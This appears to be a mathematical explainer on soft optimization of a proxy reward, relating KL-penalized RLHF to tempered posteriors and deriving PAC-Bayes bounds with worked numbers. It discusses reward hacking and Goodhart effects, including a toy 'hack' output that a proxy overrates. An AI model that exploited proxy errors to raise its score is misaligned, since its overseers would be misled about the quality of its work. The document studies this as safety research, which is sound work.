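# PAC-Bayes and quantilizer bounds as the justification for soft optimization against a proxy reward

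## Soft optimization, tempered posteriors and why they look alike

Soft optimization means raising a system's score on a measure while keeping its behavior close to behavior that people already trust. The designer starts from a trusted distribution over actions and shifts probability toward those that score well, but does not have the system always choose the highest-scoring action. Designers usually limit optimization this way because the measure is only a proxy for what they want.

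The most familiar case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which turns a text predictor into an assistant. Developers collect human judgments about which of two answers is better, train a reward model to predict those judgments, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly. In this last step, they commonly penalize the language model for moving away from the model they started with. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes this penalty as the most common way to keep the reward model accurate during training, but notes that it also limits how much the language model can learn. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points to recent large training runs that succeed without this penalty, including one with rule-based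 rewards.

When statisticians suspect that their model is wrong, they can use a tempered posterior to update their beliefs cautiously. The formula for a tempered posterior also describes the outcome of penalized training, with only the symbols renamed. This similarity may lead people to defend soft optimization as a kind of cautious Bayesian reasoning.

### The basic quantities

An action a can be a move in a game or a complete answer to a prompt. The true reward V(a) is what the designer wants from the action. The proxy reward U(a) is the measurable stand-in that the system optimizes, such as a reward model's score. The proxy error is U minus V, which is positive when the proxy overrates an action. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) uses the opposite sign, defining a "proxy gap" as V minus U.

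The base distribution P is the trusted distribution, which the designer fixes in advance. In RLHF it is the language model before the reward model has any influence on it. The chosen distribution Q is where optimization ends up. Two quantities measure how far apart they are. The density ratio Q(a)/P(a) tells how many times likelier a single action has become. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, averages the logarithm of that ratio over the actions that Q takes:

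KL(Q‖P) = average under Q of log(Q(a)/P(a))

KL is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when Q equals P, positive otherwise, and infinite if Q takes an action that P rules out. A system that always takes an action with probability 1/100 under P has a KL of log 100, or about 4.6 nats. Because KL is an average, it can be modest even when the density ratio on a rare action is large.

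### Goodhart's law as selection for proxy error

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that a pattern found in past data tends to break down once policymakers use it to control the economy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates several mechanisms behind what is now called Goodhart's law. In the most basic one, selecting for a high proxy value also selects for the errors that raise it, even if nobody acts in bad faith and the world doesn't change.

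The action that maximizes the proxy reward U tends to have a true value V below U, even when the proxy has no bias. The *AISC team report*, written by participants in a 2023 AI safety research program, sets out the argument. Suppose that the error averages zero for each fixed action. Then U is an unbiased estimate of V for any action chosen without looking at U. But the errors affect which action maximizes U, and an action with a large positive error is more likely to be the one. For example, if a thousand actions are all worth exactly 0 and have independent standard normal errors, the highest proxy reward will be about 3.2 on average, though the action that receives it is still worth 0.

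When actions differ in true reward, selecting for a high proxy reward favors both high true reward and high noise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the rule that, when the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, the optimization effort divides between the two in proportion to their variances. If the true reward V and the noise are both normal with mean 0 and equal variance, an action with a proxy reward U of 4 has an expected true reward of 2. The expected true reward is only half the proxy reward, but a higher U still means a higher V on average.

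Manheim and Garrabrant call this the regressional form of Goodhart's law. A second form, which they call extremal, can do more harm. Here selection pushes the system into a region where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds, so that further gains in U may come with losses in V. (Their other two forms, causal and adversarial, involve interventions that break the relation and agents who exploit it.)

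The standard remedy for the regressional form is to work out the expected V of each action given its observed U, and maximize that instead of U. *Embedded Agency* (2019) sums this up as "just use Bayes". The *AISC team report* notes that an agent with correct beliefs about the errors should then maximize fully, without softness. But those beliefs are hard to get right, especially for unusual actions, where data is scarce.

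### The Gibbs distribution

The standard way to optimize softly is to choose Q so as to maximize

E_Q[U] − β KL(Q‖P)

where E_Q[U] is the average proxy reward under Q and the positive number β is the price of each nat of distance, in units of reward. The solution is the Gibbs distribution, here called G:

G(a) = P(a) · exp(U(a)/β) / Z

The constant Z is the sum of P(a) · exp(U(a)/β) over all actions, and it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, proves the result with a Lagrange multiplier, but a rearrangement of the kind that *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) uses is shorter. Take logarithms in the definition of G and solve for U:

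U(a) = β log(G(a)/P(a)) + β log Z

Now put this expression into the objective. The terms in log P cancel, and what remains is

E_Q[U] − β KL(Q‖P) = β log Z − β KL(Q‖G)

The first term on the right does not depend on Q. The second term has a maximum of zero, which it reaches only when Q equals G. So G is the unique optimum, and the maximum value of the objective is β log Z.

The density ratio G(a)/P(a) equals exp(U(a)/β)/Z, so it grows exponentially with the proxy reward. If one action scores β higher than another, its ratio is e (about 2.72) times as large. An action with zero probability under P also has zero probability under G, whatever its score. Adding the same constant to every U leaves G unchanged, because Z scales by the same factor. As β grows, G approaches P, and as β shrinks toward zero, G concentrates on the highest-scoring actions that P allows. The derivation doesn't use the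 true reward V.

### The tempered posterior

In Bayesian statistics the unknown is a hypothesis θ about how some data arose. The prior is a distribution over hypotheses before anyone sees the data, the likelihood is the probability of the data if θ is true, and the posterior is the prior times the likelihood, normalized. A tempered posterior raises the likelihood to a power η first:

posterior(θ) ∝ prior(θ) · likelihood(θ)^η

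This is ordinary Bayesian updating when η = 1. When η is below 1, the data count for less and the result stays closer to the prior. *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering* (Ray, Avella Medina and Rush, 2026) lists other names for the tempered posterior (power posterior, fractional posterior, α-posterior) and attributes its popularity to its robustness when the model is wrong.

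The link with soft optimization comes from a second way of defining a posterior. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, reviews work showing that the ordinary posterior is the distribution that minimizes the expected negative log-likelihood plus the KL divergence from the prior. Under this definition, the posterior is a compromise between fitting the data and staying near the prior, and the model does not have to be true. Putting a weight of 1/η on the KL term gives the tempered posterior. Replacing the negative log-likelihood with some other loss gives a Gibbs posterior, and *A Generalized-Bayes Perspective on Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) writes its objective in this form, as expected loss plus 1/η times KL. Minimizing a loss is the same as maximizing its negative, so each part of this objective corresponds to a part of the soft optimization objective.

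| Tempered posterior | Soft optimization |
|---|---|
| hypothesis θ | action a |
| prior | base distribution P |
| log-likelihood | proxy reward U |
| power η | 1/β |
| tempered posterior | Gibbs distribution |

In statistics, η = 1 is a special value because probabilities have a fixed scale, but rewards have no fixed scale and so no equivalent value of β. Doubling both U and β leaves the Gibbs distribution unchanged, so β = 1 is not a "correct" update, and larger values are not cautious departures from one. Jewson makes the same point about general losses, whose scale has to be calibrated.

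Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, apply this correspondence to fine-tuning language models. They treat the original model as the prior and exp(U/β) as the evidence. To make this literal, they introduce a yes-or-no variable for whether a text is "optimal" and set the probability of "yes", given the text, to the exponential of its reward, so rewards must be zero or less. The fine-tuned model is then the original model conditioned on "yes". *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adopts this reading, in which a strong penalty corresponds to a modest update.

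The reading is exact when, for example, the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive. Conditioning on "yes" is then conditioning on inoffensiveness, and Bayes' rule gives the resulting distribution. For a general score, we have to stipulate the probability of "yes". Korbak and colleagues were also addressing a different problem from proxy error. Without the penalty, training drives a model toward a single top-scoring text, and they object to that collapse even when the reward is perfect. They acknowledge, among the limitations, that a reward model is always a proxy.

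### Three actions, worked through

Suppose three actions have base probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 and proxy rewards 0, 1 and 3. With β = 1, the Gibbs formula multiplies the base probabilities by 1, 2.72 and 20.09, giving 0.900, 0.245 and 0.201. Dividing by their sum, Z = 1.346, gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.18 and 0.15. Expected proxy reward rises from 0.12 to 0.63, and the KL divergence from the base distribution P is about 0.33 nats. The objective, reward minus the KL penalty, is therefore 0.30, compared with 0.12 for staying at P and 3 − 4.61 = −1.61 for always taking the third action.

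The same numbers are unremarkable in statistical inference. Three hypotheses have prior probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and the data favor the third over the first by a factor of 20. The third hypothesis rises from 1% to 15%, which is the probability anyone should give it if the likelihoods are right.

Now suppose the proxy rates the first two actions correctly but the third has a true reward of −5. Its proxy error is 8. The Gibbs distribution does not change, because it depends only on P and U. Expected true reward changes a great deal:

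| Distribution | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | KL (nats) | Expected U | Expected V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base P | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| β = 3 | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.20 | −0.01 |
| β = 1 | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.63 | −0.56 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.72 | 2.84 | 2.28 | −3.48 |

At β = 1 the proxy reward improves fivefold while the true reward falls from 0.04 to −0.56. The average proxy error is only 0.08 under P, because the bad action is so rare, but it is 1.19 under the Gibbs distribution, because that action's density ratio is about 15. Ordinary checking would not reliably have caught the problem. Someone who drew 100 actions from P and compared U with V on each would have a 37% chance of never seeing the bad action, and would then conclude that the proxy was perfect.

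In this example, the expected true reward V falls as soon as 1/β rises above zero. For any Gibbs distribution of this form, expected V changes with 1/β at a rate equal to the covariance of U and V under the current distribution. Under P that covariance is about −0.06, because the disagreement between U and V on the third action outweighs their agreement on the other two.

A positive covariance at the start also does not guarantee that stronger optimization will keep improving true quality, even if it does at first. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, builds a three-output case in which proxy and truth correlate positively under the base distribution. Two ordinary outputs have probability 0.49 each, true quality 0.9 and 0.6, and proxy reward 0.62 and 0.48. The third, a "hack", has probability 0.02 and true quality 0.4, but the highest proxy reward,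 0.64. Average quality under the base distribution is 0.743. Putting Gans's numbers into the formula shows that the average rises to about 0.86 at β = 0.05, as the better ordinary output displaces the worse one, then falls to about 0.55 at β = 0.005 and tends to 0.4 as β goes to zero.

### The question the match leaves open

Statisticians lower η to guard against overconfidence when the likelihood is misspecified. A designer raises β for a similar reason, because the proxy reward may be wrong, and this has the same effect in the formula. But in the three-action example, there were no data about which action is best. The proxy reward replaced the log-likelihood, and optimization raised the probability of the action on which the proxy was wrong.

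Soft optimization may also be defensible without the Bayesian reading. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls the KL penalty a last-resort hedge because it limits the damage a proxy can do by limiting how far the system moves, but does not repair the proxy. The post *soft optimization makes the value target bigger* proposes setting the amount of optimization by a generalization bound, a guarantee about the proxy's quality beyond the data it was learned from. Both ideas lead to inequalities that limit how badly any distribution near P can do. These include the PAC-Bayes bounds of learning theory and the bound for quantilizers, which sample from the top-scoring fraction of P. Whether such an inequality holds does not depend on calling the Gibbs distribution a posterior. The formulas for soft optimization and tempered posteriors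 coincide, but this leaves open whether the reason for using one carries over to the other.

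## Why the statistical reasons for tempering do not carry over to a proxy reward

Statisticians adjust the weight η that a posterior gives to the data. They lower η when the model is wrong, because a wrong model can make evidence look stronger than it is. When a problem has a loss but no likelihood, they have to choose η themselves. In deep learning, researchers often raise η above 1 because predictions improve. Each of these reasons relies on an assumption about data, and it can justify soft optimization only if the assumption also holds for a proxy reward.

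### Correcting overcounted evidence

Suppose a statistician wants to estimate the mean θ of a population and assumes that observations are normal with variance 1, when their variance is really 4. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (Wu and Martin, 2020) uses an example of this kind to show what η, which statisticians call the learning rate, can correct. With n observations and a flat prior, the tempered posterior is normal, centered at the sample mean with variance 1/(ηn). The sample mean's actual variance around θ is 4/n, so ordinary updating, with η = 1, gives a posterior variance four times too small. Setting η = 1/4 makes the two variances equal.

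With 100 observations, the sample mean has a standard deviation of 0.2, and the posterior compares with it as follows:

| η | Posterior standard deviation | How often a "95%" interval contains θ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 67% |
| 1/2 | 0.14 | 83% |
| 1/4 | 0.20 | 95% |
| 1/10 | 0.32 | 99.8% |

An observation with variance 4 carries a quarter as much information about the mean as one with variance 1, so 100 observations should count as 25. The posterior is centered at the sample mean for every η, and the sample mean is a good estimate of θ even when the assumed variance is wrong.

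A wrong noise model can do more damage than this. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, generated data by tossing a fair coin. On heads, X was a random point between −1 and 1, and Y was pure noise around zero. On tails, both were exactly zero. The best prediction of Y is therefore zero everywhere, which the simplest model predicted. But all the models assumed the same noise level at every X. Given 100 observations and polynomials of degree up to 50, ordinary Bayesian averaging fitted a curve to the noise, and the posterior moved toward more complex models as the sample grew. The points at zero caused this, although they lie exactly on the right curve. A mixture of complex curves that agree near X = 0 and disagree elsewhere can imitate the uneven noise, so these curves gain likelihood without predicting Y any better.

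Their remedy, SafeBayes, learns η from the data. For each candidate η between 0 and 1, it goes through the observations in order. At each step, it forms the tempered posterior from the earlier observations and computes the average log-loss of parameters drawn from it on the next observation. It then picks the η with the lowest total loss. In the polynomial example this was about 0.4, and the resulting predictions were good.

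Ng, van der Heide and colleagues (2024), in *Temperature Optimization for Bayesian Deep Learning*, give the condition behind the method. Let θ† be the parameter whose predictions are closest to the truth in KL divergence. For every other θ, the condition is

average over new data of [p(y|θ) / p(y|θ†)]^η ≤ 1

This holds at η = 1 if the model is right. If the model is wrong, it may fail there and still hold for some smaller η. With independent observations, the average of a product of n such ratios is the product of their averages, so it stays at or below 1 for every n. By Markov's inequality, the probability that the tempered likelihood of a given worse θ is at least K times that of θ† is then at most 1/K. In the variance example, the average for a parameter that is off by δ is exp(ηδ²(4η − 1)/2), which is at most 1 exactly when η ≤ 1/4.

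Jewson notes that when the model is wrong, a single η cannot in general give all parameters the right spread at once. According to *Location–Scale Calibration for Generalized Posteriors* (2025), it can do so only when the covariance of the loss's slope is proportional to the loss's curvature. Roughly, the model must overstate the evidence by the same factor in every direction of parameter space.

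Wu and Martin also tried to estimate the cutoff on a medical measure above which patients feel a treatment worked. When their logistic model was badly wrong, none of the four methods they tested for choosing η gave reliable intervals. Replacing the likelihood with a loss aimed directly at the cutoff, and calibrating η for that loss, restored 95% coverage.

### Updating on a loss

Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, developed the general theory of such updates. Suppose θ is the value that minimizes an average loss over a population, as the median minimizes average absolute error. A statistician can have prior beliefs about θ and observe data without any model of how the data arose. Bissiri and colleagues require that updating on one observation and then another give the same result as updating on both at once, with their losses added.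 They show that this forces KL divergence as the penalty for leaving the prior, and that the update is

posterior(θ) ∝ prior(θ) · exp(−w · loss(θ, data))

This is the Gibbs posterior again, with w in the place of η.

One objection to calling the Gibbs distribution a posterior is that a proxy reward isn't a log-likelihood. Bissiri and colleagues' framework answers this by allowing updates that use a loss instead, even when the information isn't random. For example, an expert might declare that θ is close to 0. Nobody has a probability model for what else the expert might have said, but a loss proportional to θ² can represent the statement. A designer could likewise treat the proxy reward as advice about which action is best, with loss −U(a) and weight w = 1/β.

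The designer would still have to justify w, because rewards have no fixed scale. Bissiri and colleagues suggest matching the expected loss to the information in the prior, giving w a prior of its own, or choosing w so that posterior intervals agree with confidence intervals. The choice can be difficult even with data. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) proves that, in a Gaussian linear model with known variance, a check that compares the observed data with data simulated from the fitted model gives the same p-value at every learning rate η.

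### The dispute over cold posteriors

Deep learning researchers often temper in the opposite direction. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights and averages its predictions over that distribution. *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020) reported that an image classifier predicted significantly better with a "cold" posterior, one sharper than Bayes' rule prescribes. The cooling in that work applied to the prior as well as the likelihood, whereas many later papers temper only the likelihood, as van Zutphen, Herceg and colleagues (2025), in *Tempering the Bayes Filter towards Improved Model-Based Estimation*, point out. (With a Gaussian prior the difference is small, since raising the prior to a power only rescales its variance.)

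On a standard image dataset, Ng and colleagues found that a tuned, colder temperature raised accuracy from 88.4% for the ordinary posterior to 92.8% when they trained with data augmentation, which uses randomly altered copies of the images. Without augmentation, accuracy rose only from 89.1% to 89.9%.

Researchers therefore suspected early on that data augmentation caused the cold posterior effect, and *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) concluded that it largely explained the effect. But Nabarro, Fortuin and colleagues (2021), in *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect*, built models that handle augmentation correctly and still found the effect. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reproduced the effect with each of these three factors on its own. Zhang (2024), in *On Cold Posteriors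 of Probabilistic Neural Networks*, found that in all these cases a wrong prior or likelihood produces the effect only if the ordinary posterior underfits the data.

Two 2026 papers show that tempering can also help when the model is correct but the posterior is approximated. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) studies linear regression with a correct prior and likelihood, replacing the exact posterior with a common approximation that treats the weights as independent. For inputs like the training data, this approximation is too uncertain on average, and cooling it brings its predictions closer to the exact ones. For inputs unlike the training data, warming works better. *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments* (Zhang and Randrianarisoa, 2026) shows that in wide linear networks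 the approximation falls back to the prior and effectively ignores the data. Cooling in proportion to one over the square root of the width can restore the correct average prediction, and cooling in proportion to one over the width can restore the correct variance, but no schedule of this form restores both.

The dispute isn't fully settled, but the competing explanations all concern how well a posterior predicts new data. They also give no general support for caution, because if the results transferred directly to rewards, they would often imply a smaller β and so harder optimization. Ng and colleagues attribute the disagreement over which direction to temper to different aims and data. Deep learning researchers want accurate predictions from large, nearly noiseless datasets, while statisticians who use generalized Bayes want reliable uncertainty estimates from smaller, noisier ones.

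### A fixed proxy supplies no new evidence

In the variance example, each observation has its own independent error, so the errors average out as n grows. The correction η = 1/4 only adjusts the statistician's estimate of how quickly this happens. A proxy reward that does not change during optimization has a fixed error for each action it is wrong about, so averaging a thousand scores of the same answer from the same reward model does not reduce the error.

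Under the addition rule of Bissiri and colleagues, updating twice on U multiplies the base distribution by exp(2U/β). This is appropriate for two independent measurements, but it double-counts a single measurement.

SafeBayes cannot choose β here either, because it needs a next observation to predict, and for a proxy that observation would have to be a measurement of the true reward V. The proxy does not supply such measurements. A designer who has them from another source can use them to choose β or to correct U. *Priors Matter* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning, found that colder posteriors did better on small video games, but the agents in that study kept receiving the games' actual rewards as they played.

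The condition behind SafeBayes has no counterpart for a fixed proxy. In the three-action example, the proxy favors the bad third action over the first by a factor of exp(3/β). This factor exceeds 1 at every finite β, and there are no new data to average it over.

*Predictive performance of power posteriors* (2024) shows that once a sample is moderately large, the temperatures in any fixed range give almost identical predictions, though Ng and colleagues note that this result does not extend to neural networks. In soft optimization no sample accumulates, so the differences between values of β in the three-action example do not shrink, however long the system runs.

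### One temperature cannot reorder the actions

Changing β multiplies every proxy reward by the same factor, so an action with a higher proxy reward has a higher density ratio at every finite β. Tempering a likelihood doesn't reorder hypotheses either. In the variance example, the order was sound because the likelihood was highest at the sample mean, which was close to the true θ. A wrong proxy may rank actions in the wrong order, and changing β would not correct it.

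Tempering does correct a proxy reward in one case. When normal noise varies as much as the true reward, the expected true reward is half the proxy reward, as in the earlier example of Goodhart's law. More generally, if true rewards have mean 0 and variance 1 and the noise has variance s², the expected true reward given a proxy reward of U is U/(1 + s²). Using this estimate in the Gibbs formula is the same as multiplying β by 1 + s². This works, as η = 1/4 does in the variance example, because the proxy overstates every difference by the same factor.

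If the noise differs between actions, one action might score 4 with a noise variance of 9 and another might score 2 with a noise variance of 1. Their expected true rewards are 0.4 and 1, so the second is better, but no β gives it the higher density ratio. Unequal noise is also more realistic than equal noise, because data on unusual actions is scarce.

### Choosing an action also selects its error

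The closest parallel between tempering and soft optimization is that overfitting also selects for error. Grünwald and van Ommen's complex curves gained weight by fitting noise, and a smaller η reduced that weight. But fitting the noise in 100 observations does not help a curve predict the 101st, whose noise is independent. The 101st observation also comes from the same population whichever curve the statistician favors.

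Optimization changes which actions occur, and so which errors count. Writing e for the proxy error U − V and G for the Gibbs distribution, we have

average of e under G − average of e under P = covariance under P of e and G/P

The ratio G/P rises with U, which contains e, so the covariance tends to be positive. In the three-action example at β = 1, the covariance is about 1.11, nearly all of the average error under G. A statistician can test a temperature on held-out data because the temperature doesn't affect where those data come from. A designer who tests β on samples from P can't rely on the result in the same way, because those samples can easily miss the bad action.

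A moderate β can still help. In Gans's example, the overrated "hack" had a probability of about 5% at β = 0.05 and 69% at β = 0.005, although it had the highest density ratio at both values. The larger β limited how far the distribution moved but did not correct the proxy's mistake.

### What generalized Bayes lacks

Loss-based updating fits a fixed proxy better than the other accounts of tempering do, because it requires neither a likelihood nor random data. A designer who treats the proxy reward as advice can call the Gibbs distribution a coherent update, but coherence only concerns how updates fit together. In the three-action example, the update at β = 1 gives the third action a probability of 15%, whether that action's true reward is −5 or −5,000. If it were −5,000, the update would still be coherent, but the expected true reward would be about −750.

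*When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (2026) recommends that analysts state whether they mean a posterior as a belief or as a decision rule. Soft optimization uses the Gibbs distribution as a decision rule, since the system draws its actions from it. Correct beliefs would not justify drawing actions at random, because an agent that has them should maximize fully, as the *AISC team report* notes.

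Bissiri and colleagues distinguish their aim, rules for rational updating, from that of PAC-Bayes, which seeks upper bounds on expected loss. They point out that minimizing such a bound does not by itself make the result a valid belief. A valid belief does not provide a bound on loss either.

*The Fine Print on Tempered Posteriors* (Pitas and Arbel, 2023) finds the same gap in ordinary prediction. Bayesian theory describes how a posterior concentrates as data accumulate, but does not readily give high-probability guarantees on how well it will predict new data after a finite sample. PAC-Bayes bounds give such guarantees, and they contain a temperature that need not equal 1. Pitas and Arbel propose this as a simpler explanation of why tempering helps. The temperature comes from the proof of the bound, and the bound holds simultaneously for every distribution one might choose, whether or not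 that distribution represents anyone's beliefs.

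## The PAC-Bayes bound, derived and worked with numbers

A PAC-Bayes bound limits how badly a predictor drawn at random from Q will do on new data. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", because the guarantee holds with high probability and up to a small gap. The proof combines an inequality about averages under P and Q with a statistical argument about random samples. The inequality involves no data, so it applies to a system's actions as well as to hypotheses.

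### The change-of-measure inequality

Suppose we know how a quantity f behaves under P and want to limit its average under Q. For any λ above 0,

E_Q[f] ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + log E_P[exp(λf)]) / λ

Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, traces this change-of-measure inequality to Kullback for finite sets and to Donsker and Varadhan for the general case. It follows from the rearrangement that gave the Gibbs distribution. Put f in place of U and 1/λ in place of β, and let G be the resulting Gibbs distribution. Then

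E_Q[f] = (KL(Q‖P) + log E_P[exp(λf)] − KL(Q‖G)) / λ

KL(Q‖G) is never negative, so leaving it out can only make the right side larger. The two sides are equal when Q is G.

In the three-action example, let f be the proxy error, which is 0 for the first two actions and 8 for the third. The distribution that soft optimization chose at β = 1 has a KL of 0.33 nats from P. The inequality limits its average proxy error to 3.76 with λ = 1 and to 1.35 with λ = 0.375, the best choice. The actual average was 1.19. No limit below 1.35 would hold for every distribution with this KL, because a distribution that gives the third action a probability of 16.9% and keeps the other two in the same proportions as in P has the same KL and an average error of 1.35.

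This calculation used the size and frequency of the bad action's error, which a designer would not normally know. The designer can still use the inequality by making an assumption about how often f takes extreme values under P.

### Sub-Gaussian and bounded quantities

The usual assumption is that f is sub-Gaussian. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, defines this by the condition

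log E_P[exp(λ(f − E_P[f]))] ≤ λ²σ²/2 for every λ

Roughly, large deviations from the mean are no more common than under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Putting this condition into the change-of-measure inequality gives

E_Q[f] − E_P[f] ≤ KL(Q‖P)/λ + λσ²/2

A larger λ shrinks the first term and raises the second. Their sum is smallest at λ = √(2KL)/σ, where the two are equal, and the result is

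E_Q[f] − E_P[f] ≤ σ√(2 KL(Q‖P))

If f always lies in an interval of length M, then by Hoeffding's lemma it is sub-Gaussian with σ = M/2, and the excess over the base average is at most M√(KL/2). In the three-action example, M is 8, so the average proxy error can rise by at most 3.26, from 0.08 to 3.34. This bound is much weaker than 1.35 because it also has to hold when errors of 8 are far more common under P than they are here.

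The sub-Gaussian form of the bound can be exact when f is normal. Under the Gibbs distribution, f has the same normal curve shifted up by λσ². The KL divergence is λ²σ²/2, so the bound σ√(2KL) is also λσ². Keeping the best of many samples also comes close to the bound. Mroueh proves that, under mild conditions, drawing n samples from P and keeping the one with the highest reward gives a distribution whose KL divergence from P is at most log n − (n − 1)/n nats. For n = 1,000 this is 5.9 nats, so with standard normal errors the selected sample's average error is at most 3.44. The actual average is 3.2, as in the earlier example of a thousand worthless actions.

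Mroueh applies the inequality to the proxy reward itself. Experimenters had noticed that the reward gained in RLHF grows roughly with the square root of KL. If the reward is sub-Gaussian under the base model, no training algorithm can exceed that rate of growth. Mroueh also warns against assuming bounded rewards, since a typical reward model ends in a linear layer whose output has no limit. (If extreme errors are too common, no σ exists and a small KL may guarantee very little.)

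### Catoni's bound

To turn the inequality into a guarantee about learning, let θ be a predictor, such as a rule that sorts images into two classes. Its loss on each example is between 0 and 1, for instance 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. R(θ) is its average loss over the population, and r(θ) is its average loss on n independent training examples. We want a low R but can measure only r. In soft optimization terms, −r is the proxy reward, −R is the true reward, and R − r is the proxy error.

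Begin with one predictor fixed in advance. Each example contributes an independent error with mean zero, confined to an interval of length 1/n. Hoeffding's lemma limits the exponential moment of each contribution, and multiplying the n limits together gives

average over samples of exp(λ(R(θ) − r(θ))) ≤ exp(λ²/(8n))

For each sample, let W be the average of exp(λ(R − r)) over predictors drawn from P. Because P does not depend on the sample, we can average over samples and predictors in either order, so the average of W over samples is also at most exp(λ²/(8n)).

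Markov's inequality states that a nonnegative random quantity exceeds its mean by a factor of 1/δ or more with probability at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, therefore,

log W ≤ λ²/(8n) + log(1/δ)

This limits the exponential moment in the change-of-measure inequality. Setting f = R − r there gives

E_Q[R] ≤ E_Q[r] + λ/(8n) + (KL(Q‖P) + log(1/δ))/λ

This is Catoni's bound, which dates from the early 2000s.

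### Why optimizing on the same data does not break it

A learner usually chooses Q by looking at the training data, which favors predictors whose training loss is low by luck. An ordinary confidence bound doesn't account for this because it applies to one predictor fixed in advance. For such a predictor, Hoeffding's inequality limits the gap between R and r to √(log(1/δ)/(2n)), which is 0.012 for 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05.

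Suppose instead that a learner tries 148 predictors that all guess at random between two classes. Each has a true error rate of 0.5, and its training error has a standard deviation of 0.005. If their guesses are independent, the best of them will have a training error of about 0.487 on average. Its training error will be more than 0.012 below its true error about two times in three, though the bound for a fixed predictor limits the probability of such a gap to one in twenty.

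Catoni's bound avoids this failure because chance enters only through W, and W does not depend on Q. When W is small enough, the rest of the proof is an inequality that holds for every Q, including one the learner picks after studying the data or one an opponent picks to make the gap as large as possible. Chugg, Wang and Ramdas (2023), in *A unified recipe for deriving (time-uniform) PAC-Bayes bounds*, stress that the statistician fixes P, δ, n and λ first, and that the bound then holds for all Q simultaneously with probability 1 − δ.

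The KL term accounts for this freedom. If Q always picks one predictor θ, its KL from P is log(1/P(θ)), which equals log M when P is uniform over M predictors. The same log M appears when we apply Hoeffding's inequality to each of M predictors and add up the probabilities of failure, a step known as the union bound. *PAC-Bayes Mini-tutorial* (Van Erven, 2014) therefore describes PAC-Bayes as a continuous version of the union bound. PAC-Bayes also works for infinite sets of predictors, and its KL term is smaller when Q spreads over many similar predictors than when it singles one out.

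### The bound in numbers

With n = 10,000, losses between 0 and 1, a KL of 5 nats, δ = 0.05 and λ = 800, the first term of the gap is 800/80,000 = 0.01 and the second is (5 + 3.0)/800 = 0.01. The gap is therefore about 0.02, so if Q has an average training loss of 0.10, its true loss is at most 0.12 with 95% confidence.

Choosing one of 148 equally likely predictors gives a KL of log 148, or about 5 nats. The random guessers from the last example would exceed a gap of 0.02 only about 0.5% of the time.

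The best λ for a given KL is √(8n(KL + log(1/δ))), which is almost exactly 800 here. With that choice the gap becomes √((KL + log(1/δ))/(2n)). At other distances from P, the gap changes as follows:

| KL (nats) | Gap with λ = 800 | Gap with the best λ for that KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.014 | 0.012 |
| 5 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 50 | 0.076 | 0.051 |
| 500 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 5,000 | 6.3 | 0.50 |

A learner who doesn't know the KL beforehand can't directly use the last column, because λ must not depend on the data. Alquier instead fixes a list of candidate values in advance and applies another union bound over them, which adds the logarithm of the list's length to log(1/δ). The powers of e between 1 and 10,000 give ten candidates. At a KL of 5, the best candidate is 1,097 and the gap is 0.023, which is about 0.003 larger than if the learner had known the best λ in advance.

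McAllester's bound, which is older than Catoni's, has no λ to choose. In the form that Alquier gives for mistakes counted as 0 or 1, the gap is

√((KL(Q‖P) + log(1/δ) + (5/2) log n + 8) / (2n − 1))

With the same numbers this is 0.044. Maurer later reduced the constants, which brings it down to about 0.026.

All these gaps shrink as 1/√n, but faster rates are possible. *PAC-Bayes, MAC-Bayes and Conditional Mutual Information* (Grünwald, Steinke and Zakynthinou, 2021) proves bounds whose complexity term shrinks in proportion to KL/n when predictors close to the best one in average loss also have similar losses on individual examples. Squared error on a bounded scale meets this condition. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure* (2026) derives tighter PAC-Bayes bounds for sub-Gaussian losses by changing the measure of distance.

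A learner may draw one predictor from Q and keep it. Alquier gives a bound for this case, with log(Q(θ)/P(θ)) in place of the KL divergence. It holds with probability 1 − δ over both the sample and the draw, provided the method of choosing Q is fixed in advance. If the predictor is 1,000 times as likely under Q as under P, the bound on the gap with λ = 800 is 0.022.

### The Gibbs distribution as the minimizer

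Since Catoni's bound holds for every Q, a learner can look for the Q that makes it smallest. Only two of its terms depend on Q, so the problem is to minimize

E_Q[r] + KL(Q‖P)/λ

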